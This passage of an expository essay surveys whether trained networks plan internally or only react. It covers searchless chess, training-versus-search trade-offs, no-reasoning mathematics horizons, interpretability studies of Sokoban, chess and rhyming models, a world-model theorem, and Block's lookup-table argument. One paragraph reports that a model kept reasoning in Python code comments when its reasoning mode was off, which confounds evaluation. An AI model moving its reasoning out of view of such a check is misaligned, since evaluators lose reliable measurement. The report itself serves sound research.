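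Searchless players have improved since 2024. The Leela team designed a transformer that plays better than Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size, with less computation. The Maia project builds networks that predict which moves human players will choose. Its latest has 79 million parameters and predicts 57.1% of moves correctly without search. The previous record was 55.9%, from a network more than four times as large that used search. Human players deliberate over many of those moves, so in this small case a trained reaction reproduces the results of deliberation better than a search does.

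### Exchange rates between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from three to nine cells wide, then had them play using different amounts of search.

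On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This held down to a search of a single position. At that rate, a program that searches 512 positions per move could play equally well without search if it were trained with about 200 times as much computation.

Whether that trade saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes *C* units of compute and all later play takes *U*. With ten times the training, the total changes from *C* + *U* to 10*C* + *U*/15, which is less if *U* is more than about ten times *C*. A courier company with thousands of robots would probably benefit from the extra training, but someone who needs one route through an unfamiliar building would do better to search for it.

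Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it might face. Training is therefore an inefficient way to improve any single move, but every later move benefits from it. Jones's networks also used a search of 64 positions per move throughout training, so the exchange rate partly measures the effect of moving search from play to training.

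The amount of training needed rises steeply with the size of the problem. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On one graphics card, Jones's program learned to play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board in a little under three hours. If the trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 19 × 19 board more than 90,000 years. A perfect reactive player of large-board Hex therefore looks out of reach by this method, although nobody needs perfect play and other programs play large boards well.

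### Answering at once

Researchers can measure what training has installed in a language model across many subjects by testing the same model with and without written reasoning. A model that must answer immediately has only one pass through its layers before it starts its answer, while writing out steps gives it more time to compute.

At the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing anything down. He expressed the result as a time horizon, the time a good high-school competitor would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every nine months. These times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would take.

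The problems came mostly from school competitions. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it answered immediately and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Its immediate score rose to 51% if the prompt repeated the problem five times or listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after it. The extra text adds no information about the problem. It probably helps because a transformer computes at every token, so a longer prompt allows more computation, although the number of layers stays the same.

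A high score without reasoning can also come from memory. On older and better-known competitions, Opus 4.5 immediately got 80% to 90% of the answers right, and it did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones. Its training data presumably included those problems and their answers, so it was in effect using a lookup table. The estimate therefore had to rely on more obscure problems.

Another difficulty is making sure that the model isn't still reasoning in writing when its reasoning mode is switched off. If it is, comparing its scores with the mode on and off isn't informative. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, Opus 4.5 did almost as well with the mode off, but it still had a tool for running Python programs, and it worked through the problems in long comments in those programs.

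Training can move some written reasoning into a single pass. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, to multiply by writing out the intermediate steps. They then removed the steps a few at a time and kept training. The final model could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it could not have memorised the products. When they trained the model on the answers alone, it couldn't get past four-digit numbers. The written steps had given the trainers something to correct.

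On any fixed set of questions, the gap between scores with and without written reasoning tends to close. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scores at least 98% without written reasoning on ten of the benchmarks in a suite of several dozen, so written reasoning can add almost nothing on those ten. The suite has so few questions the model can't answer that the analysis also tries adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumes the model would score zero on them. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had failed half the time on problems that take people a few minutes. The estimates for the two models use different tests, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but the difference is large for a single year.

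Models can complete much longer tasks when they reason in writing. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Opus 4.5, with reasoning and tools, could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. That is some 80 times as long as the mathematics problems it can solve half the time when it answers immediately, although programming and mathematics are hard to compare.

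Chess has followed the same course for longer. Leela's value network plays almost as well without search as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations per move. But Leela still gains 440 rating points when it searches, because a better network also improves the search. Its newest transformer network added more than 100 points to the searching version, which has since beaten Stockfish in top computer tournaments. As training improves, networks can do more of what used to require search, and the advantage of searching shifts to harder problems.

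## Whether a system trained only to react plans inside

Training a system to reproduce the results of a search doesn't determine how the system arrives at them. A network that has learned to output good moves may contain only well-chosen reactions, or it may have learned to build and compare possibilities before answering. The second would make it deliberative in Sloman's sense, even though its trainers rewarded only the output. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals, and they first approached it by testing counterfactual behaviour.

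### Food that has gone bad

A rat that presses a lever for food may be following a stored reaction to the sight of the lever, or it may press because it expects food and wants it. The two kinds of rat behave alike as long as nothing changes. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. Later, with the lever removed, the experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind. The experimenters then returned the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

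No rat had fallen ill from pressing the lever, so a stored link between seeing the lever and pressing it should have been equally strong in both groups. But a rat that knew which food the lever produced had a reason to stop if that food had made it ill. The rats with an aversion to the earned food did press less. They couldn't have learned to do so during the test, because the lever produced no food then.

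Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. In 1982 Adams reported that devaluing the food reduced rats' pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, as if the action had become a habit. The effect of long training is harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts in 2018.

A rat can pass the devaluation test without deliberating. The lever might trigger a memory of the pellet, the memory might trigger nausea, and the nausea might stop the rat from pressing. Sloman's definition of a reactive system allows chains of internal reactions like this one. Even a rat that does predict the result of pressing looks only one step ahead, and Sloman would call that proto-deliberative at most.

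### A win after a rare turn

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a two-step test for people. In each round, a participant first chooses between two pictures. One picture leads to a yellow screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each screen offers a second choice between options that each win money with a probability that drifts slowly over the experiment.

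A participant acting on simple habit becomes more likely to repeat a choice after a win, however that choice led to the winning screen. A planner also considers how likely each picture is to lead to that screen. If the picture that usually leads to yellow happens to lead to green, and the participant wins there, a planner will choose the other picture next time because it is more likely to lead back to green.

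| Route to the screen | Result | Habit's next first choice | Planner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Same | Same |
| Common | No win | Other | Other |
| Rare | Win | Same | Other |
| Rare | No win | Other | Same |

Daw and colleagues found a mix of both patterns in people's choices. They also scanned activity in the participants' ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had associated with habit-like learning. Its activity reflected both kinds of learning, in about the same proportions as the choices did.

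Later experiments have also found a mix of habit and planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of alcohol use disorder, uses each round to predict whether participants will repeat their first choice in the next. Winning alone has a weight of 0.66, which indicates habit. The combination of winning and the type of route has a weight of 1.35, which indicates planning. On a scale from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning, the participants averaged 0.63. A low score doesn't prove that someone can't plan, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning brought people little extra reward in the original version of the task.

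A high score doesn't prove that a system plans. The planner's column in the table lists four reactions, and a system that remembers its last choice, the screen it reached and whether it won can look up what to do next without predicting anything. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in simulations in 2015 that habits based on this kind of memory can look like planning in the two-step task.

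Training can produce such habits without anyone listing them. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on many runs of the task. They rewarded it for winning and then froze its connections, which meant it could no longer strengthen any habit. Its choices nevertheless followed the planner's pattern. It had learned how to respond to each combination of route and result, or possibly how to plan, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

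People in these experiments have had much less practice. In the version described in *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact*, participants read a detailed explanation of the two routes and had 50 practice rounds. They probably used the explanation to work out what to do, but they could have done that once, at the start, and then followed the resulting rule.

*Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* describes the task as sorting decisions by whether they seem to use knowledge of how states are related, rather than by the type of behaviour that produces them. That knowledge could be stored in a planner's map or in a well-trained reaction. Researchers have to look inside the system to tell which, and artificial networks are much easier to inspect than brains.

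### Routes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind built a recurrent network for Sokoban and other games, described in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its units are laid out like the squares of the board, and it repeats its computation several times before each move. The researchers gave it no search program and no model of the game, and relied on ordinary trial-and-error training to "discover the capacity to plan".

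In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this design. They used probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units hold while it computes. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes predicted far better from the activations than from the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for the predictions. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

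A readable plan might still be a by-product that has no influence on the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to choose a route for walking to the boxes, and in the other, a route for pushing a box to its target. It normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. In the first layer, the same change made the agent push a box the long way round in only 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

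Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. Of these three criteria, evaluation has the weakest evidence, which consists mainly of examples. In one, the agent's network first marks an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. They also made the agent wait for five steps before moving, and the plans they decoded became more accurate as it waited. During training, plans they could decode appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

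In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already found that a similar network contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to compute. Training encourages this, presumably because a few wasted steps do less harm than an irreversible mistake.

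Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole board. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square means roughly "a box here will go right" or "the agent will go up from here". When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

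The network builds a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a wall is in the way, negative activations spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take its place. If two routes leave the same square, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one level with two equally good routes, both routes remained active. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

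The method resembles the courier circuit that marks rooms outwards from the office. In both, activity spreads from square to square, and a short route is chosen because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues found no activation that measures a route's length, and they could make the agent take the longer of two routes by interfering with the timing. The network was trained only on boards ten squares wide, but it solved a level 40 squares wide after they multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4.

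### Chess moves that haven't happened yet

The chess program Leela has a policy network that rates each legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network with Leela's search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it handles each square of the board the way a language model handles a word.

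Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move, called the third move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move ends should matter to its choice of the first. They tested this by activation patching, in which they ran Leela on a slightly altered position, copied its activations for a single square, and pasted them into a run on the original position.

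In the tenth layer, pasting over the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Pasting over the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found a single connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on a copy of the network with random connections.

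Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025) tested for comparison in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He selected 609 puzzles in which two lines were about equally good and the network did not clearly favor either. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if its choice depended on the prospects of each line. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, although they were faint by then. Similar mechanisms handled the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network seems to reuse a general method. Even so, Cruz concludes that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

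Look-ahead doesn't always decide which move the network makes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Some of these winning moves were immediate checkmates. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The third move affected the rating of the first, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

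The last layers had replaced the winning move with a safer one. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering added 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference for safer moves presumably helps in ordinary games, where sacrificing a piece is usually a bad idea. The network can still count as a deliberator despite this preference, because Sloman thinks people's deliberation also competes with other mechanisms and isn't in full control. But since other mechanisms can override planning, finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

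These experiments all used difficult puzzles, and the network may play ordinary positions using simpler reactions. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' "searchless" chess network, which has a similar architecture, may have learned to look ahead internally.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model could write rhyming verse by composing each line one token at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They identified features, patterns of activation that correspond to particular concepts. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

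When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they activated an unrelated word, the model wrote a different line that led up to that word. This worked about 70% of the time across a sample of poems. Suppressing one word and injecting another changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break, several words before the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests how far these findings generalise, treats this as the strongest evidence of planning.

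Planning a line involves choosing the final word early and choosing words that lead up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen tested these two steps separately in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and steered the model towards another. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended in the new rhyme. But the models had done little to fit the preceding words to it. When the researchers kept those words and let the model finish the line without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

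*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a stricter test that also removes the first line. It measures how often a model restores the right kind of rhyme when it sees only the second line without its last word. If the model often succeeds, the second line itself must point towards the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a point in the network as an active planning site only if swapping in activations from another poem redirects the rhyme. By this standard, being able to read the coming rhyme there with a probe is not by itself evidence that the model uses a plan.

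It is unclear how far these results extend beyond poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for similar planning sites in small models writing code or recipes. The method needs distinct features for whatever is being planned, and the search found suitable ones only for rhymes. The models might still plan code in a way this method does not detect.

For Sloman's purposes, a planned rhyme is weaker evidence of planning than a Sokoban route, because a network in which stored responses compete can choose a single word from a few active candidates. A plan for a whole line would need several steps, and the Qwen experiments show little evidence of such a plan.

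### Reading a world from choices

All of this work on networks requires access to their activations. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a world model can be recovered from a capable enough agent's choices alone. Here, a world model is an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent can learn one even if its trainers didn't intend it to.

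The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent can observe the world fully, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions. It is given a goal, and it always chooses the same action for the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. The failure rate, δ, measures regret, or how far the agent falls short of the best.

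To see how the extraction works, suppose a door in the courier's building sticks, and a push opens it 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know that rate gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start by moving north, and then the door must open at most *r* times in 100 pushes, or it can start by moving east, and then the door must open more than *r* times. The first move commits the robot to one alternative, so it reveals which one the robot's policy treats as more likely.

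The researcher repeats this for every *r* from 0 to 100. The best possible robot starts east for every *r* up to 69 and north from 70 onwards, because 70 is the median number of openings. The researcher can conclude that the door opens about 70% of the time. If δ is 0.2, the robot may choose the less likely alternative, but only if the two are nearly equally likely. It must still start east for every *r* up to 68 and north from 71 onwards, so the estimate hardly changes. By doing the same for every state and action, the researcher can reconstruct the whole model.

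For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows this limit in percentage points for an event whose true probability is 50%.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 26 | 75 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it pursues long enough goals. The 75 in the first row is no constraint, because an estimate of 50% can't be wrong by more than 50 points. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability, so even a capable agent may know little about them.

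The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To choose the action most likely to reach a given state in the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is best. It would choose north over east whether their chances of success were 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, can't be used to bound any of the probabilities. A reactive system that deals with one moment at a time therefore doesn't need a world model in their sense.

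The extraction was also tested on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, the recovered model's average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents that choose partly at random also reveal a model, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds if the agent can't fully observe the world. Even an agent to which all states look alike must know the probabilities to choose well between the two alternatives. After its first move it can move at random until it succeeds, though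 it may never find out that it has.

Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, the agent might need no knowledge of the hidden world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because random wandering would be too slow.

### A model without a search

An agent whose policy contains a world model may or may not search with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, since their theorem proves only that the policy contains the information. The two couriers have identical policies, so they would answer the researcher's questions identically, and the researcher would reconstruct the same map from both. Yet the look-up courier has no component that predicts what lies behind a door. Whoever filled in its list made those predictions, and the researcher recovers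 them by comparing many entries.

The theorem makes a plain table a less plausible explanation for a general agent. In the random world, a world model consists of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. But there are 100 pairs of state and action, and any set of them can be a goal, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, goals with a single subgoal. An agent that can handle anywhere near that many goals must use a compact rule. A world model combined with a search is one such rule, but the theorem leaves open whether there are others.

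The same gap separates two readings of the trained networks. On one reading, the networks deliberate, and their units are the reactive parts that carry out the deliberation. This fits Sloman's view that a virtual machine can compare plans even though none of its physical components does. Taufeeque and colleagues take this reading furthest, calling their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning.

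On the other reading, training has produced a compact rule that makes deliberation unnecessary. Each unit in the Sokoban network responds to its neighbours, as termites respond to the soil around them, and together these responses produce a good route. No part of the network compares two finished routes. The chess network might likewise recognise patterns that extend over several moves, such as a sacrifice followed by checkmate, without working out what would happen.

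Sloman's test is whether a system can build alternatives of several steps from reusable parts and choose among them. For Sokoban, this test supports the first reading. The network's representation of "a box here will go right" is a reusable part, because it can appear in any number of routes, including routes through levels the network has never seen. The network can also hold two of these routes at once and drop one. It chooses through a simple competition between activations, as a proto-deliberative network does, but the options are routes it has just built rather than stored responses.

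The chess network is harder to classify. Cruz's results suggest that it compares alternative lines of play, but nobody has worked out how it generates them, and the evidence comes from positions chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead. The same network could be deliberative in those positions and reactive in quieter ones.

Whether these networks deliberate or only react changes what they imply for Sloman's claim about storage. If Leela's network deliberates, its 109 million parameters are no evidence that a reactive system could be that small, and training has produced the saving in storage that he attributes to deliberation. If it only reacts, it is a counterexample to his claim for one demanding game, because it chooses strong moves in far more positions than it could store one by one.

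## What behavioural equivalence shows about minds

A network that plans internally and one that only reacts might choose the same move in every position of a game, so someone who only wanted to win would have no reason to prefer either. This doesn't settle whether the two are equally intelligent. Behaviourist philosophers held that having a mind is a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. On that view, two systems that respond alike to every possible input must be equally intelligent.

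Ned Block argues against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would have done, yet only one might think. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible hour-long conversation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956. Philosophers often call Block's version Blockhead, but it is unrelated to David Chapman's block-stacking program of the same name.

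### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The simplest behaviourist definition, which counts anything that passes a Turing test as intelligent, makes the judges infallible, but real judges make mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges could also fail a machine that thinks but sounds mechanical.

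Block therefore leaves out the judge and considers defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He lets the behaviourist assume that "sensible" can be defined. The usual counterexamples show that a mind can exist without the matching disposition. A paralysed person can think without replying, and Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. These examples don't show that something could have the disposition without being intelligent, and it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

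Block then improves the definition again, replacing the disposition with a capacity. A disposition concerns what a system would do if it received certain inputs, while a capacity concerns what it would do if its internal condition were also suitable, for instance if it had working muscles and wished to take part. People who are paralysed or unwilling to talk still have the capacity to reply sensibly, so the usual counterexamples no longer apply.

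The conversation machine can also reply sensibly. It looks for a recorded conversation that begins the same way as the present one and types the next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block allows that minds can work differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but processed information differently, perhaps by translating every sentence into a logical notation before reasoning with it. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour is unintelligent. Block admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. He thinks the example works anyway, just as one can reject a definition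 of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour. An intelligent being's senses could supply only finitely many inputs in a given time, so a table could control a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. This robot would be an extreme version of Sloman's purely reactive human. McDermott doubts that anyone can really imagine its table, which would have to cover every physically possible course of events near the robot. If a jet flew over, for example, the robot might need to comment on the noise.

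### Too large and too short-lived

Block answers the objection that nobody could build his conversation machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He himself mentions a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, and Shieber later calculated that physics limits such a machine to about 27 seconds of talk.

The strength of this reply depends on whether we are asking what intelligence is, what counts as good evidence of it, or what anyone can build. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so if we define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, a merely possible machine that has this capacity without being intelligent refutes the definition. The size of the universe is irrelevant to that argument, but it does limit which machines a judge could ever meet in a test.

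Block's case is weaker when he suggests that a machine of this kind might be physically possible. He imagines a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that any amount of information could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that the holographic principle limits how much information a region can hold, whatever its matter is made of.

Block also suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and adding tricks like ELIZA's. But halving the information in each word would only double the length of conversation that a given store can cover, from 27 seconds to a little under a minute.

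The tricks might save more space, but they change the machine. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the program to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge could have given. A program that stores the name in a memory slot needs only one branch, but it no longer just looks up its replies. McDermott thinks that saving enough space this way would require solving the main problems of language understanding. We could then infer little about the replacement program from Block's verdict on the table.

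The machine also fails if the test lasts longer than its programmers expected. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could pass a test lasting 90 years, and nobody could pass one lasting 500. A critic might answer that people stop because they get bored, run out of memory or die, while the mechanisms behind their speech could in principle go on forever. Block accepts this, but points out that separating those mechanisms from boredom and memory requires talking about what happens inside a person, which a behaviourist can't do.

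This is a good answer to behaviourists, but the table still differs from a person. If the test runs for an extra hour, a person can carry on as before, while the table needs new entries, far more than it already had. Block describes a version that never runs out, because its programmers keep adding to the tape during the conversation without hearing any of it. He considers that machine unintelligent too, and if he is right, the time limit isn't what makes the original unintelligent.

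### Who thought of the replies?

Block's verdict is appealing in large part because people wrote the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but he contributes nothing to them. Block doesn't extend this criticism to machines that engineers build to learn and solve problems. Their solutions are their own, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents worked hard to develop it.

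McDermott draws a stronger conclusion from the table's origin: he would disqualify any table of replies that actors recorded in advance. He starts with an actor who pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge's messages live. Nobody would accept this as a test of a machine. Suppose instead that before each message arrives, a crowd of actors records a reply to each of the roughly 10³⁶⁷ messages the judge could type, and a device plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. Staying two messages ahead takes about 10⁷³⁴ actors, and a crowd that gets far enough ahead will have recorded the whole table before the conversation starts. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the actors' performance becomes the machine's own.

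Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence, but he noted that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the questions, while the machine's programmers never do. The machine therefore has a capacity that the radio lacks, even if other people's thinking went into it.

In a footnote, Block says he would still call the same table unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident and nobody had thought of its puns. His reason is that its processing is so elementary, so his verdict doesn't depend on where the replies came from.

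This matters for Sloman's imaginary reactive human, whose reactions would have come from natural selection, so we couldn't credit its conversation to anyone else. To deny that it was intelligent, Block would have to rely entirely on the simplicity of its processing, and he has no account of how rich a mind's processing must be. Intelligent help in making a system also doesn't show that the system itself lacks intelligence, since a student who learned chess from a grandmaster can still play intelligently.

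### Compiling Aunt Bertha

McDermott thinks a program could produce the table without any actors, and that this undermines the comparison with a toaster. He assumes that a computer could run an accurate model of how Aunt Bertha thinks, but leaves open whether the model would be conscious. The model reads a message, computes a reply, updates its store of beliefs and waits for the next message.

McDermott then rewrites this program in steps that never change its replies, similar to those compilers use to make programs faster. He first adds a clock that stops the program after an hour, then adds a separate branch for every message the judge could send first. Only one message can lead into each branch, so the compiler can work out the reply and the updated beliefs in advance and store them there. It then divides each branch by every possible second message, and continues until every branch reaches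 the one-hour limit. By then the program no longer needs its store of beliefs. The fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb remains only in the replies that depend on it. The result is equivalent to Block's table.

McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible candidate, so he thinks anyone who grants beliefs to the original model should also grant them to the table. He also rejects the comparison with a person who reads square roots from a list without understanding them, because it treats the part of the machine that finds the entries as the whole machine. The look-up mechanism may be as simple as a processor fetching its next instruction, but we can't infer anything about the program from that.

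The courier robot shows why the argument is not conclusive. The same kind of rewriting would turn the searching courier into the look-up courier, which doesn't search. Steps that preserve every response can still gradually remove a way of producing responses. McDermott allows for about 50 exchanges in an hour, so halfway through the rewriting, the machine would take its first 25 replies from storage and then compute the rest as the original model did. Each further step would leave it less to compute.

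It also matters when the computation happens. To fill in a branch, the compiler has to determine what the model would reply, and the obvious way is to run the model's own computation. If that computation amounts to thinking when the model talks to a judge, it presumably amounts to thinking inside the compiler too, although McDermott calls the rewriting mindless. The compiler would then have simulated Aunt Bertha in every possible conversation beforehand. The table would be a recording of simulated actors, and it is hard to see why McDermott should accept it if he disqualifies a recording of real ones.

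Still, McDermott shows that Block can't just assume the table lacks intelligence. Whether it does depends largely on whether a system must exercise intelligence while it responds. If thinking is an activity, a machine that only retrieves replies isn't thinking, even if someone else thought about those replies earlier. But the table may have a mind if having one means being organised to respond in the right ways. Deliberation, in Sloman's sense, is an activity, so the table doesn't deliberate even if McDermott is right that it has beliefs.

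### A fault in the conversation

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that as far as psychology is concerned there may be chaos inside.

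The machine can't discuss today's news because its programmers finished their work before the test. Block replies that someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for 25 years, can still be intelligent. The machine also receives only typed messages, so it can't respond to anything else in the room.

Block's table-controlled robot wouldn't have these limits, because its table would cover everything it could see and hear. If the robot still lacked a mind, its behaviour could hardly be the reason. A behaviourist might reply that such a robot would have a mind. Intuition doesn't help much here, since nobody has experience of anything like a table of that size.

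### Nasty surprises

Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) uses a lookup table to make a different point. It imagines a programmer far-sighted enough to anticipate every question the testers will ask. The table passes the tests, but it could produce "nasty surprises" later, when someone asks a question that isn't on the list. Countless statements about what would happen in other circumstances are true of people but false of this table.

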